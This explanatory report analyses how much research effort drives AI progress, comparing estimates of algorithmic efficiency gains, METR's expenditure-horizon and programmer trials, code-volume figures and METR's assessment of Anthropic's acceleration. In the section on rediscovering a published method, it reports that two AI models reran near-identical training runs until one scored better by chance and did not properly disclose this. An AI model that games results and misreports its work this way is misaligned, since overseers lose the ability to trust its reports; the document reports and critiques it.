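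The version with plain computing has better data, but its estimate is less stable than it first appears. When only observations from 2020 onwards are used, σ falls to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include values well below 1. A different way of calculating computing prices gives 0.89, which would make people and computing complements rather than substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also note that if this version were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, yet it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Companies may also have bought more computing per person because large models turned out to be valuable, regardless of chip prices. Whitfill and Wu's results therefore do not settle whether people and computing are substitutes.

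Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI progress could accelerate explosively if AI systems replaced human researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They show that if σ is above 1, this requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the elasticity of effort with respect to labour must exceed 1, so with an elasticity of 0.4, r would have to be above 2.5. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as the technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

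### Secrecy and shared ideas

Even perfect accounts for one company would leave out spillovers from research elsewhere. The founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, so the company started in 2021 with knowledge it had not paid for. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a model the Chinese company Moonshot had released for others to adapt. Cursor's research budget does not include what Moonshot spent, so Cursor's research will look unusually productive.

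Adding up the effort of all companies avoids this problem but counts duplicated work. Suppose five companies each spend $1 billion to discover the same training method and keep it secret, so the industry spends $5 billion on one idea. If the first company had published the method, the others could have spent their money on something else. Duplication doesn't affect the growth rate of total effort as long as the duplicated share stays constant. But if companies become more secretive, total effort will grow faster than the effort that leads to new ideas, and r will appear to fall.

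Secrecy also makes the inputs harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate pay at some companies from job advertisements and salary websites, and Cunningham and colleagues found few reliable figures for the computing used to train models since 2024. They would like companies to publish their yearly research spending and their own deflator. A company that considers this too revealing could instead ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

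Suppose the managers expect 15% more progress from doubling the researchers, 40% from doubling the computing and 60% from doubling both. The 60% gain implies a λ of about 0.7. The two separate gains multiply to almost the same figure (1.15 × 1.40 = 1.61), which implies a σ close to 1. If the managers expected a much larger gain from doubling both, people and computing would be complements. These answers would be guesses, but the company could publish them without disclosing its budget.

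## Estimates from trends: how much AI efficiency research effort buys

On a steady path, the returns to research effort, r, equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published values of r for AI and other software mostly lie between about 0.8 and 4. The exact value matters more for AI than for solar panels, because an r above 1 could mean that AI progress keeps accelerating once AI systems do the research, even without more people or chips. Both growth rates are uncertain, especially that of efficiency.

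### The same score with less training

Estimating gains in training efficiency requires each AI model's release date, its score on a test, and the amount of computation used to train it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes two ways to combine these data. The simpler one is to pick a score and look for models that reached it with less computation. If one model needed 800 units of computation in 2024 and another needed 100 units for the same score in 2026, efficiency rose eightfold in two years, or 2.8-fold a year. Few models match any given score, so one unusual model can badly distort the estimate. Some trends estimated this way imply gains of 30,000-fold a year, but Ho dismisses them as outliers.

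The other way is to fit one equation to all the models. In its simplest form, this is

score = a + b × log(training compute) + c × time

The yearly gain in the logarithm of efficiency is then c/b. Suppose that ten times more computation adds 20 points to a score (b = 20), and that each year adds 10 points with computation held fixed (c = 10). A year of research is then worth as much as increasing computation by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. This method uses more of the data, but its estimate can be badly wrong if the equation is wrong.

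Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the second approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and many later estimates of r rely on their result. From 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). They assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

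Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they try to include the later stages of training, when developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate the gain from all stages at about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's best guess in early 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

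Individual comparisons support a gain in training efficiency of several-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

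### Falling prices for the same score

If AI systems do research, the cost of running them determines how many a company can afford. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast this cost has fallen. They combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test, and multiplied the two to get the price of running the whole test. They then fitted

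log(price) = a + b × score + c × time

after rescaling the scores to allow for the fact that they cannot exceed 100%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. For models that no earlier model beat on both score and price, it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold on a test of competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it comes from only 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes no fall at all.

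Prices fall for reasons besides research, such as cheaper chips and smaller profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their price on the science test fell 4.6-fold a year. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a 3.2-fold annual gain in running efficiency, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This assumes that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. However, the title of the study they cite, by Robi Rahman, refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would make the gain 3.5-fold.

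The choice of models is a bigger problem. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware alone improved faster than that, so running efficiency appeared to worsen by 15% a year. They think ordinary models are a poor guide because developers often optimise them for speed or other tasks. This is a good reason to prefer the best models, but selecting them exaggerates progress. Even if prices and scores varied at random with no trend, the sample would show some improvement, because later models would stay in it only if they beat earlier ones in some respect.

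The rate also depends on how hard the test is. Prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores on the science test, compared with 1.7-fold at the lowest. An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, but it tracked the price per token. Newer models often use many more tokens to reason, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

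A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it, because a small model trained for longer can generally match a larger one. Work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson suggests that ten to a hundred times more training computation can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. Some of the fall in prices may therefore have come from larger training budgets rather than better methods.

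### Why the estimates differ so much

The table below shows the published figures converted into yearly gains. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some cover 80% of the probability and others 90% or 95%.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–23 | 1.1-fold | – |
| Training image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
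| Training language models, first stage only, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Running open-weight models, 2024–25 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training language models, all stages (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 2.0 to 37 |
| Training language models, all stages (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a separate paper led by Gundlach, which tested innovations by adding or removing them one at a time. Most of the gain it could explain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Gains that do not depend on scale totaled only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. For models as large as the best of that period, the paper implies a total gain of 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year. A developer who kept training small models would therefore have seen far less progress than one who kept scaling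 up.

The highest figure seems too large for better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at a tenfold gain each year their efficiency would differ by a factor of about a million, although their designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Some of that data is the output of other models, and training on it is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with 3% of the training computation. On a graph this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the 3% leaves out the computation used to train the original model.

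Test scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without improving it as much at real work, which would make efficiency appear to grow faster than it does. Ho thinks this effect is modest because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### From chess programs to language models

The most detailed data on software research come from the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 analysis of these data by Erdil and colleagues. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They converted each accepted change's estimated effect on playing strength into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so they could not rule out a value above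 1.

For four other kinds of software, including image recognition, Erdil and colleagues had only one average efficiency growth rate each, and they measured effort by the number of authors on relevant papers. An estimate from a single data point depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. All four median estimates were above 1, but the researchers trusted the chess estimate more.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For image recognition, r was about 1.4. They argued that the true value for AI could be up to twice as high, because most measurements miss improvements made after the first stage of training, and perhaps double that, because they also miss new abilities. This gave a range of 1 to 4. They then roughly halved it, to between 0.5 and 2, because past research benefited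 from a growing supply of chips. All three adjustments are educated guesses.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates with others from 2025 and adds a new one.

| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
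| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | – | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The close agreement on image recognition is weak evidence because the estimates probably rely on many of the same measurements. Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

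### Why an r of 1 matters

So far, companies have increased their research effort mainly by hiring people and buying chips. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort would grow only as fast as the systems became more efficient, because a company could run twice as many of them each time efficiency doubled. Effort R would then be proportional to efficiency A, and the idea production function would become

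growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means that r, or λ/β, is above 1.

Forethought explains this with an imaginary company that starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

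| r | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.71 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real progress would slow before then, as software approached physical limits and r fell. Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in less than a year.

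How fast progress accelerates depends on λ and β separately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases that time to about 32 months. The λ of 1.40 is doubtful, because duplicated work would normally keep λ below 1.

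### Tadepalli's estimate for current AI

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity that more copies of the same AI system can always increase. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Efficiency determines how much work a company's chips can do on the tasks open to AI, and capability determines how many tasks those are. In the model, with people and chips held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

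The efficiency condition is that r is above 1. Tadepalli calculates r from four estimates of efficiency growth, expressed as continuously compounded rates. The estimate based on the price of running models is 1.17 and gets half the weight. The other three are for training and get a sixth each: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image classifiers and 0.09 for gains that do not depend on scale.

efficiency growth = 1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92

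For effort, Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 or about 2.4-fold a year.

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort thus goes with slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. To estimate the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times. The 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, and r was above 1 in 56% of the draws.

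The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, with a doubling time of 131 days. METR's more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months would raise the ratio to about 4.1. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was lower than the capability ratio in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the ranges chosen for the inputs.

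Efficiency growth is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The calculation probably understates the problem, because the range for efficiency growth is based on the average margin of error within the four sources and ignores how much they disagree. That range runs from 0.42 to 2.02, which excludes the lowest source's estimate of 0.09.

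The next table shows the r implied by each estimate of efficiency growth. The last column uses a broader measure of effort from Ho and Whitfill, in which people make up a third of research spending and computing two-thirds. By this measure, effort grows at a rate of 1.15.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Rate | r, effort measured by staff | r, staff and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
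| Tadepalli's average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Training language models, first stage | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Running open-weight models | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training, all stages, 3.5-fold a year | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Training, all stages, 10-fold a year | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.00 |

An analyst can therefore get almost any answer from "far below 1" to "far above 1" by choosing among published figures.

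### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each new AI model must raise a company's research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that gaining one point takes about 15% more training efficiency. They assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1, so 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer to reach. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

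An estimate of the actual figure uses the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points, and 9% is below the threshold.

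The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain would be 4% per point. People are also only one input to research, so the gain for research as a whole is smaller than the gain for people.

But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It would be 19% if r were 0.8 but only about 8% if r were 2, in which case even the average of 9% would exceed it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by the time of Opus 4.8, and of little use for predicting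 when it will.

### Progress that needed more chips

All these estimates come from years when companies rapidly increased both their staff and their computing power. As with research and production in wind and solar power, it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. If half of the efficiency growth in Tadepalli's calculation required more chips, r would be about 0.5 with a fixed number of chips, instead of 1.07.

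Growing computing power can even make efficiency appear to rise when nobody has discovered anything. Analysts usually assume that a model's capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, and calculate efficiency by dividing capability by compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can go wrong:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100 and measured efficiency is 10. If the company doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400 and measured efficiency to 20. The analyst would credit research with doubling efficiency, although the algorithms are the same. If T stayed at 10, even perfect algorithms would bring no improvement.

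Real algorithms are not this extreme, but the finding that most gains depend on scale suggests that the problem partly applies to them. Chan and colleagues expect it to bias estimates of r upwards. Erdil and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, noting that hardware and software had improved at comparably rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected more computing power every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university researchers already do. Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models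 trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before his article even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if research depends entirely on larger training runs.

More efficient experiments help only if they do not also have to become larger. Companies tend to use better algorithms to train more capable models. Chan and colleagues note that if useful experiments must grow along with the best models, greater efficiency does not remove the bottleneck.

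The broader measure of effort in the last table also implies a much higher threshold for r if experiments do not get cheaper. If people make up a third of effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, r would have to be above 3 for AI workers alone to sustain an acceleration. Even the estimate of tenfold efficiency growth gives an r of only 2. Tadepalli counts only staff because the model is about AI systems replacing human workers, and acknowledges that it leaves out experimental compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

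### Mismatched data and uneven growth

The estimate of r also depends on whose staff are counted. The 0.86 comes from leading companies, whereas research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would make r 4.4. Leading companies do much of the research that matters, but they also use ideas from everyone else. Estimates that count scientific authors similarly depend on how broadly one defines the field, although Chan and colleagues note that leaving people out biases r only if their number grows at a different rate from the number counted.

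The data in Tadepalli's calculation also cover different periods. The staff growth figures are mostly from after late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates start in 2012. If research staff grew more slowly before 2022, as seems likely, dividing the older efficiency gains by recent staff growth underestimates r. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch but has no better data.

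Most other estimates of r use training efficiency, although running efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Better training produces more capable systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Tadepalli responds that the two kinds of efficiency seem to have grown at similar rates, 0.99 and 1.17, but the second figure comes only from the best open-weight models. Using the estimate for all open-weight models instead lowers the average to 0.25 and r to 0.3.

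Dividing one growth rate by the other to estimate r is also valid only when both rates are steady. Cunningham and colleagues defend this assumption because efficiency has grown smoothly, though they do not expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development. Staff growth may already have broken it. Suppose the true r is 2, with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, and effort has long grown at a rate of 0.3 a year. Efficiency then grows at 0.6. If effort growth suddenly rises to 0.86, efficiency growth will take years to reach its new steady rate of 1.72. Over the first two years, the ratio of the two growth rates averages 1.1, which is almost exactly Tadepalli's estimate, even though the true r is 2.

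## Experiments and inside assessments: does more effort speed up AI research?

Trend estimates cannot separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips, because AI companies added both at once, but researchers can hold one fixed in an experiment. Such experiments suggest that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from larger training runs, and that AI agents working alone still achieved little on hard research problems in mid-2026. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that AI has sped up progress considerably, but this evidence measures task speed, shares of work or test scores, not research effort.

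### Removing innovations one at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small modern language model, then replaced single components with older versions. They measured how much more computation each altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold gain. Some improvements probably solve the same problem, so combining the gains from published papers this way exaggerates progress.

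They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most did not. The exception was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach an easy level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and for a harder level it needed 29 times as much. At the training budgets of 2017 the gap would be about 77-fold. In a revised version of the paper, the estimated gains at 2023 budgets are:

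| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| All changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The total works out to 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. The first two changes account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms.

This weakens the link between research effort and progress because such a gain keeps growing after the research ends. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year with no change to its design. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

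An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would attribute that 63% to research done in the same year. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's calculation, this effect alone would produce an r of about 0.56, even if the new staff discovered nothing. The effect would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing.

An idea that saves little computation in a small test may save a great deal in a large one, so a company without enough compute to run large tests could discard it. This is a reason to doubt that extra researchers, human or artificial, can easily replace large experiments.

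The numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The largest model in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond that. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test changes in training data, which some researchers consider the main source of recent gains.

### What a dollar buys from people and from AI agents

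In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that compares human and AI research effort on the same budget. It is the amount of spending at which an AI agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then get stuck, so they achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two leading contestants told METR that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours of work and together cut training time by 9.8%. METR combined such interviews with an AI model's estimates for the other entries, and estimated that each 1% cut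 in training time took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved about a 4% speedup with $10,000.

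The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70–90% of what most of them spent, while the human figure includes only labour. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons dramatically, because the agents had stopped finding much. On the other hand, some of the agents' improvements were tricks that worked only for this contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

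In the human data, the labour needed for each further 1% improvement hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This implies that β, the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find, is about zero, surprisingly far below the estimates for chips or crops. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also thin, since one contestant reported spending 40 hours on an entry that the AI model had estimated at seven.

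An expenditure horizon measures research output per dollar on one problem, for agents working alone. It cannot be used to estimate how much research effort a company gains from AI, because most researchers work with agents and many research problems have no single score to improve. The July results are also becoming outdated, because by November METR had reported that AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

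### Rediscovering a published method

The speedrun mostly rewards small refinements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. Two AI models had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

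OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and neither properly reported this in its write-up. Measuring research effort by chip-hours, or output by the number of improvements the models reported, would have made the project look productive. The company would also have had to pay people to check the results, and a count of AI work leaves out that research effort.

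Two newer models failed to match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it during training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not only having them, remains a bottleneck. But the test covers one task based on one paper, and nobody recorded how much effort the original researchers put in, so the models' output can't be compared with the human effort behind the paper. The case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* provide similar evidence. Agents handled all the engineering on two questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

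### Timing programmers

People using AI tools do most AI research, and the natural way to measure how much the tools help is a randomised trial. As Willison describes METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

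That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR later repeated the trial and found some evidence of a speed-up, but the method was becoming unreliable because programmers held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks for this reason, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

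Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI would save her a quarter of her working time, but the trial would find no benefit if she submitted only the five tasks it doesn't affect. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which makes total task time misleading. Three tasks that each take three hours add up to nine hours, even if they run side by side and finish in three. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much.

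A trial of this kind measures task speed, but research output does not rise in proportion to speed if the tasks themselves change. A survey by METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two hours. That is twelve times faster, but if the chart was not worth two hours of her time, she gained much less than the 110 minutes saved. Task speed can also understate the gain, when AI lets researchers attempt more valuable work that takes just as long.

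Surveys inside companies have further problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported is hard to interpret without knowing what they were asked or how long they spent answering. In another Anthropic survey, four of 18 respondents thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few respondents, one changed answer would move the result by almost six percentage points. METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and how it framed the questions.

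### Lines of code

Companies can count code rather than rely on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. According to its October securities filing, engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much by the third quarter as in 2024.

Nobody thinks research output rose as much as that. Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure might mean in a July note for METR (2026). If coding took a share s of a researcher's time before AI, and coding and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree, then

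gain in output = (gain in code)^s

If s is 50% and each line of code is worth as much as before, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much output. The table shows the result for other values of s, and for when half of the new code is padding.

| Share of time spent on coding before AI | All the code is useful | Half the code is padding |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
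| 50% | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 4.8 times | 2.8 times |

The answer could be even lower. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could at most double the number of experiments. A researcher who wrote eight times as much code would then get no extra research from most of it. One reader of Kwa's post similarly reported that it is now possible to test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. Kwa still thinks AI has more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and says others at METR disagree.

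People are only one input to research. If they account for 40% of research spending and computing for the rest, as in an earlier example, a 2.8-fold gain in their output raises research effort about 1.5-fold. With a λ of 0.7, that effort makes progress a third faster. A company that produces eight times as much code could therefore be progressing only a third faster. These values are assumed, but with any plausible values the gain in progress is much smaller than the gain in code.

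### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a weakness given how the models in Epoch AI's test described their own work.

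Claude's share of research work is a poor guide to how much research gets done. Suppose the research consists of fixed tasks, Claude does 26% of them at no cost, and people spend the time they save on the other 74%. The company then gets through 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much research. The gain is smaller if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would have bothered with before. It could be larger if Claude does so much work on its part that less human work is needed elsewhere.

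The same arithmetic makes it risky to extrapolate the share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. In the fixed-task example, a share of 90% allows ten times as much research, and a share of 99% allows a hundred times as much. Most of the effect therefore depends on the last few percentage points, where a one-point error in the estimate greatly changes the result. Even with a share that high, the company would need enough chips to run the extra experiments.

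### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One can measure whether models are improving faster instead of measuring what goes into research. METR did this, with unusual access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, training compute and headcount.

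METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

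This is the best available evidence that AI research has sped up, but it measures the pace of capability improvement, so research effort has to be inferred. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 1.67. That corresponds to 1.67 times as much research effort if λ is 1 and 2.8 times as much if λ is 0.5. If improvements were also getting harder to find, effort must have risen by more. The calculation also assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress, which is doubtful when, as METR notes, models are reaching the top scores on many of Anthropic's tests.

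The 80% is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Soon after the assessment came out, a pseudonymous writer offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but they did in late 2025, in a very similar way. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration when it included other developers, since their earlier rate of improvement already included OpenAI's speed-up.

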